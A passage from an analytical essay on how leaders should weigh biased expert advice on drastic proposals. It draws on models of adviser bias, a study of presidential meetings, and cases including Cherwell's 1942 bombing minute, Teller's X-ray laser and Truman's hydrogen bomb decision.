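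A leader who waits for a dove to recommend force will reject much sound drastic advice, because the dove in the example stays silent in 60 per cent of the cases where force is warranted. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, recast Calvert's problem as a game in which the adviser knows the facts and the leader chooses the adviser. In their model, the leader does best with an adviser whose leaning exactly matches his or her own. If the adviser is too strongly opposed to a project that the leader favours, the leader expects the objection whatever the facts and goes ahead anyway.

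An adviser whose views match the leader's exactly is less attractive if the adviser has to work to find out the facts. Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, studied advisers who share the leader's aims but start with different beliefs. An adviser who disagrees with the leader has more reason to look for evidence, but also more reason to hold some of it back. On balance, the leader does better with an adviser who disagrees at least a little.

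### Feigned reluctance

If leaders give more weight to advice that goes against an adviser's known leanings, advisers can exploit this by disguising their leanings. A hawk who has cultivated a reputation for caution will be more persuasive when calling for a strike. A leader who mistakes the hawk for a dove will put the chance that force is warranted at 67 per cent when the true chance is 27 per cent.

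Even a few hawks posing as doves make a dove's call for force much less persuasive. Suppose the leader knows that one in ten apparent doves is really a hawk. A call for force from an apparent dove then raises the chance that force is warranted to about 52 per cent, instead of 67. If one in five is a hawk, the chance rises to only 44 per cent, and a leader who needs to be more than 50 per cent sure will refuse. Genuine doves lose influence too, so the leader also refuses advice that deserved consideration.

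Advisers can disguise their leanings without lying. Migrow and colleagues point out that unelected advisers often keep their political views private because this makes their advice more credible, and cite earlier work by Stephen Morris on advisers who want to appear impartial. A leader may therefore have only a rough idea of an adviser's leaning.

But a hawk who wants to pass for a dove has to argue for restraint in real cases, and will sometimes get it. That may be acceptable to someone who cares about one decision above all others, such as a scientist with a single favourite project. It makes less sense for someone who wants force used often. Reluctance is therefore more convincing when the adviser has a long record of it on decisions that mattered, and when the leader learned of it from that record and not from the adviser's own account, since any adviser can claim to have always opposed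 this kind of thing.

### Extreme options as decoys

An adviser can also propose an extreme option without wanting anyone to adopt it. In *Crisis and Confrontation*, a memoir extract published in Time, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, described how government departments responded when Nixon asked for choices. He wrote that a department typically places its preferred option between two absurd ones, so a president who knew nothing could satisfy the departments by "blindly choosing Option Two of any three choices submitted to him".

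According to The Harvard Crimson's *Kissinger in the White House*, Nixon dreaded receiving a single recommendation that hid the agencies' disagreements and that he could only accept or reject. The "options" system was meant to prevent this. The White House asked each agency for its recommendation, and Kissinger and his staff screened them before they reached Nixon, which shifted some control over the list from the departments to Kissinger. Because he ran this system, Kissinger was not a neutral witness to the problem it was meant to solve.

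Experiments on shoppers suggest that the trick can work. In a typical design, some people choose between two products, and others choose among those two and a third that is more extreme than either. The product that is now in the middle tends to be chosen more often. Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, in *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016), combined 142 experimental observations and found that the preference for middle options is robust. However, Neumann and colleagues report in *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* that the size of this preference depends heavily on how researchers set up the experiment and very little on who takes part.

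Longer lists bring a different risk. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies, with 9,671 people, in which consumers chose objectively more extreme options from larger sets than from smaller ones. A larger set usually contains several extreme options instead of one, so each seems less extreme. A leader who asks for six options instead of three, hoping to avoid Option Two, may find a drastic course easier to accept because the list includes two others like it.

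None of these participants was choosing a military strategy, and a president, unlike a shopper, can question the people who wrote the list. The middle option is some evidence of what is reasonable if a disinterested staff has set out the full range of workable courses, but not if the department that wants Option Two also wrote Options One and Three. A leader can test for this by asking the department to defend the extremes, or by asking someone else what they would put on the list.

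### Hawks and doves in 2,685 meetings

These models describe what a careful leader should do with a biased adviser, while *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) examines what American presidents did. It uses records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, including 791 formal National Security Council meetings, split into 104,504 contributions by 1,134 people.

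To test whether hawkish advisers produce hawkish decisions, the researchers needed a measure of hawkishness that did not depend on what people argued for in the meetings. They used Cold War surveys of American foreign policy elites, which included 15 questions such as whether to contain communism by force. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the answers from a respondent's background, including party, education, decade of birth, and military, combat and diplomatic experience. They then applied the model to the backgrounds of the people in the meetings and adjusted for the two parties' changing positions on foreign policy. The scores are rough because they are based on biography, so they would miss a general who had privately turned against war.

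In a sample of 425 meetings, advisers who scored at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than those at the 20th. Jost and colleagues note that advisers might gain influence by arguing against type, but on average they did not do so. Feigned reluctance therefore cannot have been the general rule, though a few advisers could easily have used it skilfully without changing the average much.

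The researchers next counted 950 decisions about adversaries, 702 conflictual and 248 cooperative. They averaged the hawkishness of the advisers at each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more often. The predicted number of conflictual decisions per meeting rose from 0.14 with the most dovish set of advisers to 0.42 with the most hawkish. An ordinary change of personnel would matter much less than a move between those extremes. The president's own estimated hawkishness made almost no difference (0.26 against 0.28), but that result is weak because the data cover only eight presidents.

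A president who has already decided on a tough line might appoint hawks, invite them to the meeting or let them do the talking. The advisers would then reflect the decision instead of causing it, much as Truman had let Acheson know his leaning before the hydrogen bomb recommendation arrived. Jost and colleagues tried to deal with this in several ways:

- They compared meetings within the same administration, which holds the president constant. Only 4 to 18 per cent of the variation in hawkishness lay between administrations, so presidents were not simply hiring people like themselves.
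- They controlled for the topic of the meeting, the departments represented, American power and recent challenges to the United States.
- They set the meetings aside and tested whether the hawkishness of the council's senior members predicted new military disputes month by month, which it did over 501 months. A president cannot produce that result by choosing whom to invite to a meeting.

These steps make it hard to attribute the whole result to selection, but selection may still explain part of it. A president's existing intentions can differ between two meetings on the same topic, and hawks may speak up more when they sense that he agrees with them. Presidents also choose senior advisers for reasons that are hard to measure. Malis found that, in 51 democracies between 1966 and 2018, leaders from dovish parties were more likely to appoint hawkish defence ministers than leaders from hawkish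 parties were to appoint dovish ones. In his model, such appointments can deter adversaries or protect the leader from criticism at home. Letterie and Swank show that a leader who needs parliament's approval may pick an adviser whom parliament will believe.

In these records, advisers' leanings make a difference to decisions, which should not happen if leaders simply overrode them. The effect held in both crises and calmer periods, and for both experienced and inexperienced presidents. Presidents also sought advice often. In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of their contributions were requests for information or opinions. The pattern may differ under a dictator who punishes dissent, or where subordinates say what the boss already believes.

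In the example with the hawk and the dove, a leader who needs to be more than 50 per cent sure would never use force on the hawk's advice but would sometimes use it on the dove's, so swapping the dove for a hawk would make that leader more peaceful. The swap makes the leader more warlike only if the threshold for using force is between 14 and 27 per cent, close to the leader's initial estimate of 20 per cent. That presidents became more warlike with hawkish advisers therefore fits leaders who were often nearly undecided, or who did not fully allow for their advisers' leanings. Jost and colleagues favour something like the former, since even experienced leaders face many problems on which they have few settled views. But their analysis does not distinguish between advisers giving a president a view and changing one the president already held. They suggest that later work could use their data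 to do so.

That distinction matters a great deal for extreme recommendations, because a leader is less likely to be undecided about them. The study counted threats, troop movements and increases in military spending as well as uses of force, and 417 of its 950 decisions came from Eisenhower's administration. A president could follow his advisers' leanings on hundreds of such decisions and still refuse every proposal for a first strike. An average over groups of advisers also doesn't measure how much one trusted scientist can influence a leader who has nobody else to ask.

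## Relying on one trusted adviser: Churchill and Cherwell, Reagan and Teller

Winston Churchill and Ronald Reagan each listened closely to one physicist about a drastic proposal. Frederick Lindemann, who became Lord Cherwell in 1941, argued in 1942 that Britain could break Germany's spirit by bombing its people out of their homes. Edward Teller told Reagan in 1982 that lasers powered by nuclear explosions could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Britain bombed German cities and Reagan launched a missile defence programme, but both leaders already leaned towards those policies, so the advisers may have had less influence than the outcomes suggest. Churchill also flatly refused another drastic proposal that Cherwell supported.

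### How Cherwell gained Churchill's trust

Churchill and Cherwell met in 1921 and soon became friends. According to Langworth's *Frederick Lindemann*, which defends Churchill against a critical podcast, Cherwell could explain complicated theories in terms anyone could follow. Churchill needed the help, having twice failed the entrance exam for Sandhurst, the army's officer school, because of his mathematics (Downing, *Churchill and the scientists*). The International Churchill Society (2022) says he nearly venerated Cherwell's "beautiful brain".

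In October 1939 Churchill, then in charge of the navy, asked Cherwell to assemble a small group of economists to collect statistics. He kept the group when he became prime minister in May 1940 and placed it outside the normal machinery of government. *Catalogue of the papers of Frederick Alexander Lindemann* (Alton and Latham-Jackson, 1981) describes how it worked. Cherwell could look into anything to do with the war except military operations and personal appointments. He sent Churchill short minutes and coloured charts, often with a recommendation or a draft order for Churchill to sign and send to the minister concerned. Roy Harrod, an economist in the group, recalled bitter cabinet disputes when Churchill produced Cherwell's figures and the responsible ministers challenged them.

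Cherwell got on less well with other scientists. In the mid-1930s he sat on the government's air defence committee under the chemist Henry Tizard. Three members resigned in 1936, and the air minister dissolved the committee and re-formed it under Tizard without Cherwell. In 1940 Tizard was the most senior scientific adviser employed by the government and Cherwell had no official position, but Churchill's rise reversed their positions. The novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow, who knew both men, told their story in his 1960 lectures, *Science and Government*. In a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2013), Snow wrote that one conversation showed Tizard his authority was over, and that Tizard resigned within three weeks.

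### The minute of 30 March 1942

By early 1942 Britain's bombing of Germany was in trouble. The Butt Report, which Cherwell had sponsored, had compared bomber crews' claims with their photographs in August 1941. Of the aircraft that had reportedly attacked targets in the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, only one in ten had come within five miles of them. Churchill had Bomber Command conserve its strength over the winter. The navy wanted long-range bombers for the war at sea, and in February 1942 a senior minister told Parliament that the whole policy was under review.

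Cherwell sent Churchill his minute on 30 March. Webster and Frankland's official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive against Germany* (1961), reproduces it in full. The calculation has six steps:

1. In raids on Birmingham, Hull and elsewhere, each ton of bombs that fell on a built-up area had made 100 to 200 people homeless.
2. A bomber would fly about 14 missions in its lifetime and carry about 3 tons on each, or roughly 40 tons in all.
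3. If those 40 tons fell on built-up areas, each bomber would make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.
4. Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. Together they would carry 400,000 tons.
5. If half of that fell on Germany's 58 largest towns, they would receive 200,000 tons.
6. At 100 to 200 people per ton, 200,000 tons would make 20 to 40 million people homeless. The 58 towns had about 22 million inhabitants.

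Without writing out the last three multiplications, Cherwell concluded that most of the inhabitants, about a third of all Germans, would lose their homes.

Cherwell then turned to morale. He wrote that people seemed to mind losing their house more than having friends or even relatives killed, and that Hull had shown signs of strain when bombs had demolished only a tenth of its houses. Britain could do ten times as much harm to each German town, he argued, and there seemed "little doubt that this would break the spirit of the people". His arithmetic did not support that conclusion, which rested on impressions of how people in British towns had reacted.

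### What the critics disputed

Tizard answered on 20 April. The official programme allotted Bomber Command 8,115 aircraft, but experience suggested that factories would deliver no more than 85 per cent, or about 7,000. He pointed out that if every bomber flew its 14 missions and was then lost, the force would be no larger in mid-1943 than it was already, which he called "quite unthinkable". Keeping some aircraft in reserve would reduce the tonnage further. He also thought it unsafe to assume that more than a quarter of the bombs would hit their targets, because crews had to navigate at night under heavy opposition and new radar aids would not arrive until about April 1943.

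| | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers delivered by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons carried to Germany | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Share falling on towns | one half | one quarter |
| Tons falling on towns | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| People made homeless, at Cherwell's rate | 20–40 million | 5–10 million |

The two estimates of tonnage on target therefore differed by a factor of four, but other accounts give a wider gap. Patrick Blackett, the navy's director of operational research, put Cherwell's overestimate at 600 per cent, and Langworth writes that Tizard and two other scientists put it at 500 per cent.

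Webster and Frankland point out another weakness that neither man corrected. If one ton makes 100 people homeless, 40 tons do not necessarily make 4,000 homeless, because some later bombs fall on houses already destroyed. If bombs fell at random across the towns, Cherwell's 200,000 tons would make about 60 to 84 per cent of the inhabitants homeless, and Tizard's 50,000 tons about 20 to 37 per cent. On that assumption, Cherwell's conclusion that most people would lose their homes holds if his tonnage is right, but fails if Tizard's is.

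The claim about morale was even weaker. J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman, who surveyed the effects of bombing on Hull and Birmingham, published their findings on 8 April, after Cherwell had written his minute. They found anxiety, but no mass antisocial behaviour and no measurable effect on either town's health.

Cherwell conceded some of the numbers but kept his conclusion. He told Tizard that he had used the round figure of 10,000 partly "to save the Prime Minister the trouble of making arithmetical calculations". In his *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard, 22/4/42*, he maintained that even on Tizard's lower figures, bombing would be catastrophic for Germany. Tizard had not denied that it would do great damage, but he doubted that it would be decisive and feared that Britain might lose the war at sea while it waited to find out. He argued that because the risk was so great, the government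 needed to be convinced that success was very likely. In the formula for adopting advice, he thought that *L*, the loss if the advice was wrong, was large enough to require a high *p*.

Post-war evidence supports Tizard's doubt that bombing could be decisive by mid-1943. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that Allied bombing made about 7.5 million Germans homeless over the whole war, far fewer than Cherwell had expected from British bombers alone in 15 months. Germany's economy was also further from collapse than British planners had believed. Webster and Frankland report that most German factories worked single shifts and that the number of domestic servants hardly fell during the war. In 1943 Germany had 2.15 million machine tools, more than twice as many as the British had estimated, so its industry could recover quickly from a raid. But even Tizard had underestimated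 how well the Germans would withstand both bombing and defeat in Russia.

### Did the minute change the policy?

Snow called the friendship between Churchill and Cherwell the purest possible example of "court politics", meaning attempts to exert power through someone who has a great deal of it. He recalled a normally tough and intelligent man saying that the prime minister and "Prof" (Cherwell) had decided, so nobody else could say no. Snow thought that one scientist whom nobody could check had moved Britain towards bombing houses.

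Snow's description of the minute is unreliable. In a passage reproduced in Just Quotes' *Lindemann's Plan*, he wrote that Cherwell, as a member of the Cabinet, gave it a paper in which he proposed bombing working-class houses and promised to destroy half the houses in towns of more than 50,000 people. Cherwell did not receive his first ministerial post until December 1942. He wrote the minute to Churchill, who circulated it to the Defence Committee. The minute concerned towns of more than 100,000 people and did not mention social class.

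Langworth argues instead that the Air Staff, the air force's planners, devised area bombing in late 1941 and that the War Cabinet approved it in February 1942, so the minute only reinforced a settled policy. Langworth is right about the sequence, because a directive of 14 February 1942 had already made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main object of attack. The next day Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, added that crews should aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or factories. But Webster and Frankland show that the policy was less settled than Langworth suggests. The Defence Committee had accepted area bombing in principle in 1941, and Churchill had agreed to resume the offensive, but the committee never ruled on the air ministry's February plan. The chiefs of staff could not agree on it, and in mid-March their deputies had still not officially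 seen the directive.

Area bombing was therefore under way when Cherwell wrote, but the division of bombers between the campaign and the navy was still undecided.

Churchill had also seen almost the same calculation in September 1941, when Portal sent him a plan for 4,000 bombers to destroy 43 German towns with 15 million inhabitants. The Air Staff had calculated from the German raid on Coventry that six attacks, each with one ton of bombs for every 800 people, would put a town beyond hope of recovery. That totals one ton for every 133 people, close to Cherwell's one ton for every 110 (200,000 tons for 22 million people). But the Air Staff had assumed that only a quarter of the aircraft would attack the target, while Cherwell assumed that half the bombs would hit built-up areas.

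Churchill was scathing about the earlier plan. He told Portal that bombing would be at most a heavy and increasing annoyance to Germany, and that only a quarter of British bombs hit their targets. In a second reply he warned against expressing confidence in bombing "in terms of arithmetic". He recalled that the government had provided 750,000 hospital beds for air-raid casualties because of pre-war forecasts, and had never needed more than 6,000. Even if bombing made all Germany's towns largely uninhabitable, he wrote, its war industry might carry on. These objections would also have been a good answer to the minute Cherwell wrote six months later. Yet in the same reply Churchill said that he had no intention of changing the policy of building the largest possible bomber force. Since he kept the policy while rejecting the forecast, he probably did not need Cherwell's forecast to persuade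 him.

Cherwell's minute was more useful to people who wanted bombers. Sir Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, called its calculations "simple, clear and convincing" in his *Minute, Sir Archibald Sinclair to Winston Churchill, 6/4/42*. He and Portal said the forecast depended on four conditions: factories had to build the bombers, the bombers had to survive 13 or 14 missions on average, half the bombs had to reach their targets, and nobody could divert the force to other work. Tizard disputed the first three a fortnight later. The fourth was what the air ministry was asking for, so the forecast Sinclair endorsed could come true only if the government granted his own department's request.

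He was also not an independent second source, since he had asked the Defence Committee for much the same policy in February. J. W. Baker, the air ministry's director of bomber operations, did check Cherwell's figures, but only against an estimate by another air force officer who, like Cherwell, supported bombing. In his *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, Baker found only slight differences and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough to do decisive damage.

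On 16 April the government asked a judge, Mr Justice Singleton, for a neutral opinion on what bombing was likely to achieve in the next 6, 12 and 18 months. He reported in May that he expected good results but did not think bombing could win the war by itself, and that much depended on whether Russia held out. He could not decide which estimates of the damage to Britain were correct, so he had no baseline for measuring the damage to Germany. The head of the navy quoted the report to support his own case, and Portal replied that it proved nothing.

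Webster and Frankland conclude that Cherwell added little new, but that his position and timing "did much to insure the concept of strategic bombing in its hour of crisis". They give more weight to the events that followed. Bomber Command burned much of Lübeck and Rostock in the spring, and on 30 May about a thousand of its aircraft heavily damaged about a third of Cologne. In September Churchill ordered an increase from 32 to 50 squadrons by the end of the year, and the force reached 44. That was far short of 4,000 aircraft, and six squadrons were moved to the war at sea during 1942. Churchill also rejected the claim of Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, that bombing could win the war alone, and treated it as preparation for an invasion. Churchill therefore adopted a reduced version of the proposal, and Cherwell's minute was one of several reasons.

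Churchill eventually turned against the bombing for a different reason. In his *Minute, Winston Churchill to General Ismay, 1/4/45*, he asked for a review of area bombing because a ruined Germany would cause great difficulties for the Allied forces occupying it.

### A proposal that Cherwell could not get through

Cherwell's closeness to Churchill was not enough to get Britain to seek talks with the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb in 1944. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Allies to work out international control of the weapon before anyone used it. That meant telling the Soviet Union about a project Churchill had kept secret from most of his own Cabinet.

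Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, found in the British archives that senior officials supported Bohr, whom historians have often described as a lone crusader. The most important was Sir John Anderson, the minister who ran the British atomic project and had studied the chemistry of uranium. On 21 March 1944 Anderson told Churchill that the world could have either international control or an arms race with the Soviet Union. He recommended briefing the War Cabinet, the service ministers and the chiefs of staff, setting up a study under the foreign secretary, and inviting the Russians to help shape the scheme "in the near future". He added that Cherwell fully supported him.

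Churchill refused, and did so again in April. He wrote "What can they do about it?" beside one of Anderson's requests to tell more people about the project. Anderson's group then hoped that Bohr's scientific prestige would persuade Churchill. Cherwell delivered a letter on Bohr's behalf from Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, and went with Bohr to see Churchill on 16 May. Dale had worried about Bohr's vague way of speaking and his "inarticulate whisper", and wanted him to prepare a short summary. Churchill kept interrupting Bohr to talk to Cherwell about other things, and Bohr later said, "He scolded us like two schoolboys." At the end of the meeting, Churchill told Bohr that he would welcome a letter from him as long as it was not about politics.

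The officials next helped Bohr to see President Franklin Roosevelt, hoping he would persuade Churchill. Bohr left their August meeting thinking that Roosevelt was sympathetic. In September Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and rejected an international agreement. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. Cherwell and the others protected Bohr from personal consequences but stopped promoting his idea.

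In the earlier worked example, a leader who is almost certain that an adviser is sound follows even very distant advice. Churchill trusted Cherwell about as much as a leader is likely to trust anyone, but did not follow his advice on Bohr's proposal. He may have trusted Cherwell on science and numbers but thought himself the better judge of diplomacy, which was the subject of the proposal. Or his own view may have been too firm to change. Hymans argues that Churchill wanted a permanent union of British and American interests and treated the atomic partnership as a step towards it, so any third party would spoil it. Churchill had approved the project in 1941 with the remark that he was personally "quite content with the existing explosives", and Hymans thinks he did not grasp how far the bomb would change international politics until he read the full report of the first test in July 1945.

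Other historians believe that Churchill had long wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Either way, he had already made up his mind about the proposal. Jock Colville, one of his private secretaries, wrote that pressure from people Churchill liked seldom had any effect unless the argument itself impressed him. Langworth quotes this to dispute the podcast's account of Cherwell's power. Colville's remark fits the events of 1944 well but those of 1942 less neatly, since Churchill circulated Cherwell's calculations that year after dismissing much the same argument from Portal.

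Churchill may have made the second error, rejecting good drastic advice, when he refused Bohr. Stalin might have rejected any offer, so nobody can say whether control would have worked. But Churchill also turned down the study Anderson had proposed, which would have cost little and committed Britain to nothing.

### Teller and the X-ray laser

Edward Teller campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, helped to found the Livermore weapons laboratory, and in 1957 lobbied Eisenhower against a ban on nuclear tests. Reagan visited Livermore in 1967, soon after he became governor of California, and heard Teller and his colleagues describe research on missile defence.

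By the early 1980s Teller was promoting a new device, the X-ray laser. Engineers would surround a nuclear bomb with thin rods and aim them at missiles in flight. When the bomb exploded, its radiation would turn the rods into hot gas that gave off powerful beams of X-rays just before the blast destroyed the device. Livermore scientists believed that an underground test in 1980 had shown the effect. They were still a long way from a weapon that could find, aim at and destroy missiles thousands of kilometres away.

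Teller put the idea to Reagan at the White House on 14 September 1982 and asked for more money. Reagan wrote in his diary that Teller was pushing an exciting idea for using nuclear weapons with lasers to destroy enemy missiles far above the earth. On 23 March 1983, Reagan announced on television a research programme to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics nicknamed Star Wars.

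Reagan had wanted such a defence for years, so Teller may have been less decisive than that sequence suggests. In 1979 Reagan toured the headquarters in Colorado that watches for attacks on North America, and learned that the United States could track an incoming missile but not stop it. His adviser Martin Anderson then drafted a campaign paper suggesting a missile defence. Reagan also disliked both nuclear weapons and relying on the threat of retaliation. He adopted Teller's goal more readily than the X-ray laser Teller promoted. His speech did not mention the laser or any other particular device, and officials presented the programme as a search for non-nuclear defences.

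The more immediate encouragement came from the military. On 11 February 1983 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Reagan they favoured giving more attention to missile defence. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy, had pressed this view on his colleagues after talking to Teller in January, so Teller also had some influence through the chiefs. But the chiefs had not proposed a major public initiative and did not expect one within weeks.

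A few members of the National Security Council staff prepared the announcement in secret. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser and a physicist whom Teller had recommended for the post, learned of it only days before the speech. George Shultz, the secretary of state, found out two days before and objected. Reagan had consulted the military on the general idea, but he gave his scientists and diplomats almost no time to examine the announcement. Working this way can prevent leaks, but it also excludes most of the people who might find a mistake.

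Teller's strongest claims came after the speech. In December 1983 he wrote to Keyworth that work on the X-ray laser was entering its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons development at Livermore, thought this badly misleading and drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it. A year later Teller told Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, that a single device the size of an executive desk might be able to shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff objected again and resigned his post in 1985. Physicists at Livermore and its rival, Los Alamos, found that faulty instruments might have made the laser look brighter than it was.

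In 1987 the American Physical Society, the main professional body for physicists in the United States, published a study of lasers and particle beams as weapons. The study group, which had access to classified research, estimated that even in the best circumstances scientists would need a decade or more of intensive work to learn whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack. The candidates they examined needed to improve at least a hundredfold in power and beam quality, and scientists had yet to confirm much of the basic physics of the X-ray laser. The study showed that Teller had talked of engineering far too early, though it did not prove that missile defence was impossible.

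Reagan had committed only to research, not deployment, which limited the loss if Teller was wrong about the laser. The announcement was harder to take back than the research because it tied Reagan's reputation to the goal and alarmed the Soviet government.

### Agreement, arithmetic and access

Cherwell and Teller each told a leader that science could deliver something he already wanted. Churchill had few other ways to strike at Germany in 1942, and Reagan wanted an alternative to retaliation. Both proposals were close to what the leader already favored, so by the measure of advice distance neither was extreme, however drastic its consequences. This makes it hard to credit either adviser with the decision, and Cherwell had no influence when he backed a proposal that Churchill disliked. A leader who hears what he or she hoped to hear also has less reason to test it.

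Both leaders also received technical claims that they were poorly placed to judge. Reagan could not have checked the brightness of an X-ray laser, for example. But Churchill knew enough to question the weakest number in Cherwell's minute. He had told Portal in September 1941 that only a quarter of British bombs hit their targets, and Cherwell now assumed that half would. New navigation equipment gave some grounds for hoping for an improvement, but Churchill could still have asked Cherwell to justify the change. He needed no mathematics beyond multiplication to do so, and Cherwell had rounded his figures to make the arithmetic easier for him.

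The scientists who doubted the numbers had no easy way to reach either leader. Tizard addressed his criticism to Sinclair and Cherwell, who were both committed to the bombing plan. Woodruff's correction did not leave Livermore. Access alone would not have been enough, since Bohr spoke to Churchill in person, with Cherwell beside him, and failed to persuade him. The British navy, which had its own stake in the outcome, could argue against the bombing plan at the highest level and won some aircraft. No comparable opponent had time to organise against Reagan's speech.

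## Accepting the technical judgement and refusing the policy: the hydrogen bomb, missiles and preventive war

Churchill could have questioned Cherwell's arithmetic but didn't. Other leaders have accepted their scientists' technical judgement of a weapon but rejected their advice on what to do about it. They can do this because a recommendation rests on several premises, and only some are technical. A physicist can judge whether a bomb will work, but whether it would make the country safer also depends on what rivals do, and whether anyone should own it is a moral question.

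Suppose a leader is 90 per cent sure that an adviser's technical premise is true and, if it is, 30 per cent sure that the political premise is too. The chance that both are true is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 per cent. If the adviser then proves the technical premise beyond doubt, that chance rises only to 30 per cent. A leader can therefore trust an adviser's technical competence almost completely and still have good reason to refuse the recommended policy.

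### The premises of October 1949

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee for more than a technical judgement on the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that the Commission wanted to know whether the United States would use such a weapon if it had one, and whether it would be worth 2, 5 or 50 existing bombs. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington over the last weekend of October. They heard from a diplomat, physicists and General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought the weapon's main value was psychological.

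The General Advisory Committee gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years. It added that no experiment short of a full test could show whether a design worked. Critics later accused the scientists of exaggerating the difficulties to support their moral objections. Herbert York replied, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, that the estimate could hardly have been more positive. Truman had good reason to believe an estimate that went against what the committee wanted. But it also helped those who wanted to build the bomb, because if the Americans could probably build one, the Russians probably could too.

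The committee was less sure of the weapon's military value. One bomb could devastate hundreds of square miles, but the members could not say whether it would destroy a given area more cheaply than fission bombs, the kind used on Hiroshima. In December one member, the physicist Lee DuBridge, compared the two. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area. He thought that about 30 fission bombs could do the same job on any realistic target. Each Super would use material for about eight fission bombs. After allowing for other costs, he concluded that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed.

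The six members in the majority wrote that building the Super would not deter the Russians from building one, and that if the Russians used theirs, the United States could respond with its existing stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that holding back would set an example and place some limit on total war. Their moral premise was that nobody could confine such a weapon to military targets, so it "might become a weapon of genocide".

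All eight members agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment, but they did not oppose nuclear weapons as such. In the same report they called for more fission bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield. They also backed research on the "booster", a fission bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to improve its efficiency.

The majority wanted an unconditional promise never to build the Super. Fermi and Rabi made their renunciation depend on the Soviet reply, and supported it with the technical claim that the United States could very probably detect another country's test without sending inspectors. Galison and Bernstein find a gap in this reasoning, because a conditional promise implies that the United States would need the Super if the Soviet Union built one, yet Fermi and Rabi also wrote that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. Neither group addressed the disagreement.

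The scientists' recommendation had also changed much faster than their technical judgement. The committee had supported slow work on the Super since 1947. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member, that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Nine days later he signed the majority's statement. On the Saturday of the meeting Fermi still thought the country had to explore the weapon, but on the Sunday he and Rabi called it evil "in any light". Oppenheimer later said that Conant, who objected on moral grounds, had changed his mind. A leader who knew this history would have had reason to rely more on the committee's technical judgement than on its advice.

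### Strauss's reply and the divided commission

Lewis Strauss, the commissioner who had pushed hardest for the bomb, sent his own answer to the president on 25 November. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) accepted the committee's odds and thought the work might take only about two years. He argued that the Russians could build the weapon and might already be well along, that "a government of atheists" would not hold back for moral reasons, and that the United States should never be less well armed than a possible enemy.

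The commissioners had told Truman that perhaps ten of these bombs might pollute the atmosphere dangerously, and the committee's majority had cited the same fear. Strauss corrected the estimate, reporting that later studies put the number at many hundreds.

Strauss considered the commission competent to advise on whether the bomb would work, how long it would take, how much scarce material it would need and what it would do. He wanted the Defense Department to judge its military value and the State Department to judge how allies would react if the United States renounced it. He then gave his own opinion, citing conversations with military experts, that the weapon might be critically useful against a large army.

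Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, had already sent Truman the commissioners' joint memorandum. All five commissioners accepted its eleven technical premises but split three to two on what to do. Some of the premises favoured the bomb's opponents. One was that, by 1956, a Super programme might not let the United States destroy a much larger area than it could by making more fission bombs. Another was that the country could probably detect the first Soviet test.

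Better technical information would not have settled the disagreement between Strauss and the physicist Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents. Strauss wrote out three questions, and Smyth answered them on the same sheet. Smyth agreed that it was reasonable to presume that the Russians could build a Super and to assume that they might try. When asked whether the United States could afford not to have one, he wrote "I don't know" and asked in return whether it could afford the international situation that it had helped to create.

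Others attacked the moral argument against the Super. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, asked Truman what moral line separated one Super scorching 1,000 square miles from 143 fission bombs destroying the same area. DuBridge answered that nobody needed to draw such a line, because a large new step towards weapons of terror would worsen the country's moral position, whatever it already was.

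### What Truman accepted

By late January the opposition had weakened. Smyth hinted to Congress that he might now support the bomb, and Sumner Pike, another of the three original opponents, no longer knew what he thought. Lilienthal was the only commissioner who still clearly opposed it. The Joint Chiefs had estimated that developing one weapon and finding out whether it worked would cost $100 million to $200 million, and had told Truman that the country could easily afford this.

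Truman accepted his scientists' estimate that the hydrogen bomb was probably feasible but rejected the policy they had attached to it. The advisory committee and the commission's majority had also wanted him to explain the weapon to the public, but he ordered officials to release nothing more without his approval. Two weeks later he watched Oppenheimer, Einstein and others discuss the bomb on television. By Lilienthal's account, he remarked that the country needed such great intellects and their ideas, but had to balance them with other kinds of people.

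Truman's decision of 31 January committed the country only as far as a test of the hydrogen bomb. Acheson had wanted the recommendation to say that the president was putting off any decision to produce the weapon, but he took the passage out after Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, objected. That left no formal point at which anyone had to decide whether to continue.

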